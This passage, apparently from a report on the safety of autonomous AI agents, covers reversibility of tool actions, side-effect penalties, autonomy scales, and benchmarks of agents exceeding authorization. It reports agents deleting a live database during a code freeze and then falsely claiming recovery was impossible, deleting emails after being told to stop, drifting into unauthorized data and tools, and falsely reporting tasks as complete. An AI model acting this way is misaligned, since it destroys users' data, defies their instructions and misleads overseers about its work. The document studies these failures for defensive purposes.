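They rated 536 tools that agents can use and put 62% in the "no effect" class. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 115, or 57%, irreversible. That share is far above 0.8% because it counts each available tool once, however rarely agents call it. The ratings are also drafts they made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, he agreed with 75 and rated another 67 tools as harder to undo than the drafts had.

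The same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored text in a richer editor. Reversibility depends on where the agent takes an action and who has the authority to restore what was there before, not on who approved the action.

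Undoing an action can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved original. In all four versions of the test, the restore erased the second writer's work along with the agent's edit. Merging the changes kept the later work, but when both had edited the same line, the merge had to stop and leave the file unchanged. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original state would have passed.

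Many actions are only partly reversible. *POLAR* (2026), a system that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse, scores each action's reversibility from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, while one that allows only compensation loses a fraction of it. If the full weight is 1 and the loss is 10%, a refundable purchase would score 0.9. Some actions are reversible only while a condition holds, and their score drops to 0 when it ends. For example, a company can revoke a scheduled payment only until the cut-off. The score doesn't measure severity, so the size of the payment doesn't affect it.

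### Rolling back the agent but not the world

A harness can return an agent to an earlier point by cutting its context back to what it contained then. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes this internal state, which the harness can always roll back, from the state of the world, which it can roll back only in part. If the harness returns the invoice agent to a point before a payment, the payment is not undone, but the agent no longer has any record of it and may pay again. Wang and colleagues report that current rollback systems allow agents to repeat payments in this way.

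Agents can also repeat a payment when a service doesn't answer, even without a rollback. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated episodes, many with faults such as a request that times out. In some episodes, the action had gone through but the confirmation was missing. Frontier models instructed to act exactly once usually checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of these episodes. In other episodes, the original request was still in transit, so the same check found nothing. The agent then sent a new request, and both took effect in 56% of these episodes. Li proves that checking cannot rule out such duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit.

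Payment services already have a remedy for duplicates, the idempotency key, which is a reference attached to a request. The service acts on each reference only once. When Li let every service accept keys, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had either left the key off its first attempt or changed it when it retried. Wang and colleagues point out that the model rewrites its request after a rollback, so a key derived from the original wording may no longer match. A key that the harness builds from the supplier and invoice number would avoid this.

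Duplicates are also easy to miss. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task. A company that relied on such reports might not learn of a second payment until it reconciled its accounts, and the delay would probably reduce the share it could recover.

An agent's success rate on ordinary tasks doesn't reliably show how well it recovers from faults. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of 2,880 fault-free trials. When the testers injected faults into the trials that the agents had been able to complete, the agents recovered in only 46.7%. Research on agents has also paid little attention to undoing effects. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some kind of rollback in just 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it. If the invoice agent relied on wrong bank details, the company could use those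 links to list every payment it needs to try to recover.

### Formal measures of side effects

Classifying tools takes a judgment about each one. Researchers have also looked for a general measure of side effects that needs no list of forbidden actions. Most of this work comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. If a designer rewards a robot only for crossing a room quickly, the robot has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. The designer can give it one by subtracting a penalty for changing the world:

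task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the state after the action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot with a suitable β would walk round the vase but still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the difference by what the agent can no longer bring about. In the simplest case, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it cannot. Relative reachability is then:

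d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state y, and |S| is the number of states. The result is the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

A room with two places to stand and one vase, which may be whole or broken, has four possible states. An agent that has done nothing can reach all four. Once it breaks the vase, it loses access to two of them, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. With two vases there are eight states, and the penalty is 4/8 for breaking one vase and 6/8 for breaking both. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in either case, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

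The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. When the baseline was the starting state, agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, because eating it was irreversible. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems, but this baseline works badly where doing nothing is dangerous. A driverless car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it would get no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

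Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea as attainable utility preservation. They gave the agent a set of extra goals and penalised any action that changed how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could later earn under extra goal i if it took action a now, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale is usually the sum of the values for doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose three extra goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and a shortcut would change their values to 10, 4 and 12. The penalty is 0 + 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 30. With λ at 0.67, a shortcut worth 1 falls to 1 − 0.67 × 8/30 ≈ 0.82, so the agent would prefer a slower route worth 0.9 that leaves all three values unchanged.

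Gains in the agent's ability to achieve the extra goals count as well as losses, because an agent that finds a way to avoid being switched off becomes better able to achieve nearly any goal. The extra goals do not have to resemble what the designer cares about. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent a side effect.

Their basic version failed when an effect was delayed. In one test, the agent would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled the off-switch. At the first step, it could do nothing and still disable the switch at the second, so the comparison showed hardly any difference. If staying on is the only extra goal, their settings give a penalty of 1, but comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. Looking further ahead can fix this, but it requires a model of what happens next. Wrong bank details pose the same problem for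 the invoice agent because the loss comes only when later payments go out.

Neither measure transfers directly to agents that use email and databases. Calculating exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues considered this impractical beyond gridworlds, and nobody can list the states of a company's systems. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in tests before deployment.

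Some recent work keeps the comparison with a baseline but drops the list of states. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, penalise an action when other models or simple checks score it very differently from a safe default. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a baseline to decide which actions an insurer should price. An action counts if it changes an external record compared with doing nothing, and the agent alone cannot undo the change within agreed limits of time and cost. This definition covers payments and emails but not the agent's reasoning.

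### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a service for building and running apps, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company report quoted in the Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, and it reportedly also produced fake data and fabricated test results.

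The agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. According to LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work" on 18 July, the same day he posted about the deletion. SFist (2025) reported that Replit later confirmed a restoration from backup. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint. According to the guide, the rollback discarded everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, so Lemkin could still have lost some legitimate work in recovering the records.

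The deletion was severe and far-reaching, but only a small share of the data could not be recovered. That share could have been much larger if Lemkin had believed the agent's claim that the data was gone for good and given up, because backups expire. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, users on the Core plan can now restore a live database only to a point within the past seven days. People therefore still need to check the backups when an agent says its mistake is permanent, and they may have limited time to do so.

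On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. According to Replit's *Production databases* page, agent sessions now connect to the development database, which reduces what a mistaken deletion can affect whether or not the agent obeys a freeze. The separation also applies to recovery, so a checkpoint rollback now restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the live database, which must be restored separately.

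A loss that affects fewer people is not always easier to undo. Vanlightly recounts that in the same month, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out. Far fewer people depended on those files than on a company's database, but an ordinary folder has no checkpoints unless its owner has set up backups.

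## Scales that grade autonomy

Once an organisation has estimated how often an agent will fail and how much damage a failure would do, it has to decide how much the agent may do without human involvement. Engineers used numbered scales for such decisions long before language models existed. These scales measure different things, and none fully describes an agent's limits.

### From undersea machines to cars

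Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early scale in 1978. Liu and colleagues note that it was designed for undersea teleoperation, the remote control of underwater machines. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 up it acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ mainly in whether it has to tell the person afterwards, until level 10, where it ignores the person.

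This scale treats a task as one decision. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level. In their model, the invoice agent could be near the top of the scale for reading emails and at level 5 for making payments.

The most familiar scale today is the six-level one for cars from the engineering body SAE International (2021). At level 0, the car gives only warnings and momentary help. At level 1, it supports the driver with steering or speed, and at level 2 with both. At levels 3 and 4, the car drives itself, but only under limited conditions, and at level 3 the driver must take over when prompted. At level 5, it can drive itself under all conditions.

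The limited conditions make up the feature's operational design domain, which is when and where its makers designed it to work. For example, a feature might work only on motorways in dry weather. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* notes that the levels apply to features, not whole vehicles, since a driver may have a feature switched off. The levels also depend on the roles that the designers intended, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A level 2 feature therefore does not become level 4 when the driver falls asleep.

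An agent's autonomy level also needs a domain. The company might let the invoice agent work alone on sterling invoices from existing suppliers with a purchase order on file. An invoice in euros would then go to a clerk, even if the agent could probably process it.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the role an agent leaves to its user, who may be a person or another agent. They treat autonomy as a design decision, so developers could use the same model and tools to build an agent at any level.

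| User's role | How the work is divided | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | A clerk opens each invoice, asks the agent to find the order, and schedules the payment |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time | The agent does the routine invoices while the clerk sorts out the disputed ones |
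| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can comment or pause it, but may be unable to take over | The agent plans the batch and asks how to treat an order that has only half arrived |
| 4. Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off | The agent prepares all 50 invoices and waits for the clerk to approve the payments |
| 5. Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | The agent pays all 50 invoices and deals with any problems itself |

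When a level 4 agent cannot find a purchase order, it asks the clerk, whereas a level 5 agent keeps trying solutions or changes its approach, which could mean searching old emails or paying without an order. A weakness of level 4 is that the agent has to identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues leave open how it could do so reliably.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" also proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would run private tests and then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before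 working with the agent. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding, for example, a tool for changing bank details.

The proposed test starts by giving the agent tasks with no user involved. If the agent reaches a set success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, the testers repeat the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and so on until it succeeds. This works for a competent agent that stops and waits for approval, because it would stall in the first round. But the test measures how much help an agent needs, not whether it asks for any. An agent that never asked and often paid the wrong amount would need a lot of help, so it could be placed near the bottom of the scale even though it acts alone.

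### Permission, capability and agency

Zheng and colleagues object that the five roles come with no procedure for choosing among them. The ExxonMobil team uses two scales instead of one. Capability levels run from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy levels run from A1 to A5, and each has an informal name for what the person does:

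- A1, "hands on": the person does the task and calls the agent for small parts of it.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent advises, and the person acts.
- A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision.
- A4, "mind on": the person sets goals and constraints but does not approve each step.
- A5, "mind off": the person sets policies, and the agent makes the decisions.

Capability sets the maximum, so a C3 agent can be allowed A3 at most. Reviewers then choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system. A company can later raise or lower the allowed level without assessing capability again. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

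Reviewers have to assess the capability of the system as a whole, because rating its agents one by one can underestimate it. The company's drilling-data system consists of several C3 agents, but the whole system is C4 because together they can work through a goal with several steps.

At A3, each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some way of limiting the harm. The invoice agent could schedule a payment for a later date without approval, since the company could still revoke it, but a same-day payment would need approval. The rule is less helpful for changes to bank details, because a reviewer might class a change as reversible and overlook the payments that follow it.

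Safin and Balta keep the five user roles but cross them with five levels of agency, defined as what an agent can perceive and affect. An agent at the lowest level works only with the text it receives. The next three levels add safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts. The top level adds changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. A new tool raises an agent's agency only if it lets the agent accomplish something new in the task at hand.

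The resulting grid can describe agents that a single scale would misrepresent. One of their example agents scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It has very high autonomy, but they consider it viable even under strict compliance rules because it cannot alter any official record. Another sends formal notices, but only when an official triggers each one. The hardest case to justify is an agent that files procurement documents by itself and writes to official records at every step.

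Safin and Balta also draw curves through the grid to show that an agent with more autonomy should usually have less agency. The curves are sketches with no formula or data behind them. A company can use the grid to compare two designs, but not to work out how much agency to remove before it stops checking each payment.

### What a level leaves out

An autonomy level means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues based on the AI's role and one that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the levels of driving automation. "Consultant" refers to the AI in Morris and colleagues' scale but to the user in Feng and colleagues', and the level numbers don't match either.

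| Scale | What level 3 means |
|---|---|
| SAE International | The car drives itself under limited conditions, and the driver takes over when asked |
| Morris and colleagues | A person and the AI work together as equals |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The AI does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions |
| Feng and colleagues | The agent leads and consults the user |
| Zheng and colleagues | The agent acts under supervision |
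| Shajari | The agent takes consequential actions by itself, within set bounds |

On Shajari's scale, a level 2 agent needs approval for every consequential action, and level 4 adds the right to delegate authority to other agents. A supplier's advertised "level 3 agent" could therefore be one that pays invoices on its own or one that needs constant supervision.

Even on an agreed scale, giving the whole agent one level has the same fault as a single on-off switch. The company can avoid this by giving each kind of action its own level, much as SAE grades driving features rather than whole cars. The invoice agent might then have level 5 autonomy for reading emails and level 4 for making payments, while a clerk keeps control of bank details. Levels can also differ by type of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) treats autonomy as a spectrum that depends on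 task complexity, and compares it across work domains and skills.

Levels also don't specify amounts, durations or targets, so an operating envelope has to set them separately. Suppose two companies run invoice agents at the approver level. One requires approval for any payment above £500 and the other for any payment above £50,000. In a run of 50 payments, the first agent could send at most £25,000 without approval, while the second could send £2.5 million. Rating their agency as well doesn't distinguish them, because both make payments, which puts them at the top of Safin and Balta's agency scale.

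### The older argument about levels

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were arguing about levels of automation well before AI agents existed. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a US military advisory panel, reviewed many studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful" for design. It objected that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator, and that they wrongly suggest a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. The panel wanted designers to decide who does what in each phase of the mission.

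Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 aviation report on several airlines that had given their pilots rigid definitions of levels of automation. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations cannot be ranked in a single order. The airlines concluded that the definitions assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist" and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

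Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels predict how well people will perform. A well-known review had pooled 18 experiments and found that levels did predict performance, but only four had any participants who weren't students. When Jamieson and Skraaning combined those four with their own study of nuclear plant operators, 12 of the 15 correlations between level and outcome were zero. This is weak evidence in either direction, because the method counted any statistically insignificant difference as no difference, and small studies often miss real effects.

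According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), David Kaber and Mica Endsley defend levels against such criticisms. They argue that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that a system's level can change during a task, and that designers have to decide how to divide control whether or not they use a scale. Regulators and buyers have another reason to want a scale. Liu and colleagues cite the SAE levels as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice, and they use Feng and colleagues' five roles in their own risk framework. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, included a table of levels in its design standard (*Automation*, 2003).

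Both sides can be right, because a shared vocabulary does not have to predict human performance. A buyer who asks for "approver level for all payments, on Feng and colleagues' scale" tells suppliers something useful, even if nobody can say how carefully the approver will read. For this to work, different reviewers have to assign the same agent the same level. Zheng and colleagues make this a design goal, but leave to future work how consistent reviewers are in practice.

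### Whether to allow full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against developing agents at the top level of its autonomy scale, because the risks to people increase as they hand more control to an agent. The scale has five levels, from a model with no influence on what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code. At each step up, the model takes over a decision that a person used to make, such as which function to run or when to stop.

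They argue that autonomy amplifies faults that language models already have. An inaccurate model that only calls a tool may choose the wrong one. In a multi-step agent, one error leads to others, and in a fully autonomous agent nothing limits how far the errors can go. Misplaced trust adds to the risk because it leads people to hand more control to unsafe systems. An agent that is free to write and run any code might also override human control, and people could then no longer correct its other faults. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

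Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy has benefits, for example for people who need assistance. Their evidence comes from research papers, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports. It supports the claim that more things can go wrong as autonomy rises, but it does not measure how often they do, or whether the harm outweighs the benefit in a given use. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the more limited claim that full autonomy in complex real-world settings is premature "at this stage of development".

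One objection to a blanket ceiling is that autonomy without agency may be fairly harmless, as with the agent that monitors legislation. Feng and colleagues expect the risks of level 5 to outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think it may still be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, or if developers can show that human involvement would make the result worse, for example because the information is too complex for people to follow.

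Sometimes there is also no time to ask a person for approval. The National Academies describe a system on US fighter aircraft that takes over the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent, and credit it with saving several lives. The system is a counterexample to the rule that a person must approve every serious action, but not to Mitchell and colleagues' position, because it does one narrow job and writes no code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that keeping a person in the loop is often impractical in software too because decisions come too fast, as in chat applications with millions of users. The report recommends sandboxing, which restricts how an agent can affect the world, but says this isn't always possible when the agent's job is to act in the world.

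Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise automated systems for long periods lose the attention and skill they need to step in. Two of the three also wrote the 2025 paper. Their new argument weakens the case for semi-autonomous agents as a safe default, but it does not support full autonomy, since an agent that acts alone gives people even less practice. The three propose redesigning the supervisor's job to include breaks, rotation and regular work without AI.

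The strength of the case for a ceiling depends on what "fully autonomous" means. If it means that no person takes part during a run, a ban would rule out the agent that monitors legislation but still allow an agent to pay out large sums with the approval of a clerk who has stopped reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", and their case is much stronger on that definition. Such an agent has no real operating envelope, because it could write code to get around any limit the company set. A company can refuse to build one and still let its invoice agent match invoices to orders overnight without supervision.

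## How often agents exceed limits they have only been told

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails anyway. Her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), include a screenshot in which she tells the agent "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW", the name of the agent software, while it continues to issue commands to clear the inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

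Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that Yue lost her entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) put the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. By her account, the real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the agent's context, which removed her instruction, the agent's only direction to wait.

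### How agents lose instructions

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. On a long run, the results of tool calls fill that space. Before it is full, the harness usually has a model summarise the run so far, which is called compaction, and the agent continues from the summary instead of the full record.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to "side constraints" when an agent's context is summarized. Side constraints are instructions about how to do a task that stay in force for the rest of the session. Because a task still makes sense without them, a summary can give the goal, the progress and the next step correctly and still leave out a rule to ask before acting.

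They recreated Yue's case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and its user had told it not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had dropped the user's rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule.

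Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One possible reason for the remaining deletions is that a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional and spam emails.

In a larger test with many kinds of side constraint, the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the setting. Longer contexts generally made the losses worse. A separate program that picked out the constraints and attached them to each summary kept more than 90%. Most of the models tested were small, so the best current ones may lose less. But the problem also occurs in real coding sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction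 in these sessions dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

If the invoice agent's rule about bank details appears only at the start of a run, the agent is most likely to forget the rule late in the batch, after reading dozens of emails. The company can have the harness add the rule back to the context after every compaction. That protects against forgetting, but agents also break rules that are still in their context.

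### Overreach with the instruction in view

Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents exceed their authorization in October 2026 with a test called AuthorizationBench. Each task has an authorization contract, which contains the user's instruction, a list of criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions the instruction does not authorize. A run completes the task if it meets at least one of the criteria, and overreaches if it includes at least one of the unauthorized actions. The two judgments are independent, so an agent can complete the task and still overreach. In one task, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and let it consult a forum. The agent found the correct fix but also posted a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account.

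Zhang and colleagues varied 44 documented cases of overreach to produce 286 tasks, in settings from travel to healthcare. The test environment does not block the unauthorized action, and it always leaves a permitted way to finish the task. A simulated user replies if the agent contacts it and refuses anything out of scope, but never volunteers where the boundary lies. Four models attempted every task once at each combination of two reasoning-effort levels and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

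The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one GLM 5.3 configuration. Compaction cannot explain either of those two rates, because both came from a harness that did not use it.

| Runs compared | Overreach in the first group | Overreach in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Unauthorized action directly harmful, and not | 17.9% | 20.8% |
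| Malicious instruction planted in the task, and ordinary pressure | 17.6% | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, and did not | 14.0% | 21.6% |

Letting a model reason for longer made no overall difference. The rate fell by up to 5.9 percentage points in some configurations and rose by up to 5.6 in others, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

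The third row is more surprising because security work on agents concentrates on attackers who hide commands in documents or web pages, yet ordinary circumstances led to more overreach than these attacks did in matched versions of the same tasks. These circumstances include a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden one, an urgent item next to the assigned work, and a colleague without authority who makes an extra action sound reasonable. The invoice agent would meet all of these in a normal week. A supplier who writes "please just update our details, we do this every year" may be honest.

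Agents that consulted the user overreached less often, and the difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This is only an association, because the agents chose when to ask. Some tasks may make the boundary easier to notice, so that an agent is more likely both to ask and to hold back. The simulated user was always available and never approved anything out of scope, whereas real users may be away, change their minds or approve requests without reading them. Even if asking caused the whole difference, an agent that asked in every run would still overreach in about 14% of them.

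These rates come from tasks built to tempt the agent to overreach, so a company cannot use them as a forecast. Suppose the invoice agent overreaches 19.2% of the time when it is tempted. If only one run in 50 contains a temptation, it would overreach in about 0.4% of runs, or roughly once a year if it does 250 runs a year. If every run contained five temptations, and the agent's responses to them were independent, it would overreach at least once in 66% of runs. AuthorizationBench's runs also stopped after 35 turns or about five minutes, so they show little about how overreach builds up over a run of 200 calls.

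### Shortcuts and unspoken limits

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a shortcut outside their authority looks useful. Its Authorization Drift Benchmark, published in November 2026, defines an agent's boundary by four things, illustrated here with examples for the invoice agent.

- Data: what it may look at. It would cross this boundary by searching a manager's mailbox to settle a query about an order.
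- Tools: what it may use. It would cross this one by correcting a supplier's bank details when its job is only to pay.
- Scope: what it may try to achieve. It would cross this one by negotiating new payment terms along the way.
- Time: how long it may continue. It would cross this one by watching the inbox for new invoices after it had finished the batch.

The benchmark's term for overreach is "drift", and a run counts as drift if it includes even one such action. Each of the 648 tasks has a permitted route that is sufficient and several shortcuts. In one task, the agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. Some agents also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The results of permitted tool calls contain details that make such a step look natural, but no instruction to take it.

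Cao and colleagues ran 13 models on these tasks. The six that completed more than 90% of tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. The table shows five of the 13.

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed without drifting | Completed, among runs without drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
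| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% | 81.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% | 25.9% |

A model that makes little progress on a task has few chances to overreach, which may partly explain why Llama-4-Maverick looks the safest by far. Even when it did not drift, it completed only about a quarter of its tasks. The last column shows this weakness, because a model that kept to its limits and could also do the work would score highly there. Ministral-3-14B, a fairly small model, finished fewer tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but finished far more of them without drifting.

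The same problem affects claims that a better harness has made an agent safer. When Cao and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B write a plan before carrying it out, its drift rate fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of its drift-free runs that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%. By these figures, it completed about 37% of tasks without drifting before the change and about 21% after it.

The shortcuts were seldom necessary. In 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run across eight models completed the work without drifting. But a human reviewer judged the permitted route feasible in only 14 of 20 sampled tasks, so in some cases the agent may have had no practical way to finish without a shortcut.

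Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test because they kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took one of the planned shortcuts. This removed tasks where agents easily behave well. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model with the highest drift rate, did half of those trial runs, so the filter may have inflated its rate in particular. The boundary used to measure drift also includes professional norms that nobody had stated to the agent, so part of the measured drift is a failure to infer a limit, which a clearer instruction might have prevented.

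Two other results can help decide where to put checks. When agents collected unauthorized data, they usually did so in the first half of a run, while they tended to expand the task or carry on too long in the second half. For the three models that drifted most, a task that produced drift at least once did so in about 85% of runs, so running the agent again would seldom prevent it.

### Whether more capable agents overreach more

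The two benchmarks' results appear to conflict. Among the 13 models Cao and colleagues tested, those that completed more tasks generally drifted more, but Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completion and overreach across their 24 configurations.

Much of the difference probably comes from which models each study tested. Cao and colleagues included weak models that could hardly use the tools, so those models had little ability to overreach, for example by searching the wrong mailbox. Three of the four models Zhang and colleagues tested completed about 95% of tasks, which leaves little variation in completion to compare with overreach. Among those three, the configuration with the lowest rate of overreach used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the one with the highest used GLM 5.3.

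The strong models in the drift benchmark varied similarly. Their success rates were within about two percentage points of each other, but their drift rates differed by 17 points. Size did not explain the difference either, since the largest Qwen model drifted less than a Qwen model with under a tenth as many parameters. Most likely, a model needs some competence to overreach at all, and other factors, perhaps its training, then determine how often it does. A company should not assume that a more capable model will keep to its limits better or worse.

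### Agents with real accounts

Both benchmarks use simulated users and services. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues instead gave agents email accounts, a chat service, files and a command line in a live laboratory setting. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and damaged the systems they ran on. Several agents reported finishing a task when the system's state showed they had not.

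In one case, an agent had agreed to keep a secret for somebody other than its owner. It had no tool for deleting the email that contained the secret, so it wiped its own local email set-up instead. This seriously damaged its owner's tools, and the email stayed on the provider's server. The study describes eleven such cases and gives no rates. Some involved deliberate manipulation, so not all are overreach in the sense used here.

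Users have also reported many cases of overreach outside the laboratory. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, mostly from software forums. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorized access; some complaints received more than one label. It rated 40.7% as doing no real damage and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people seldom post about uneventful runs, so the collection shows what kinds of trouble users notice but not how often they occur.

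### Cheating as a different failure

An agent cheats when it makes a task look done, or scores well on it, without doing what the user intended. A company can catch some cheating by checking the result, but this check can miss overreach, because an agent can exceed its limits and still produce a perfect result.

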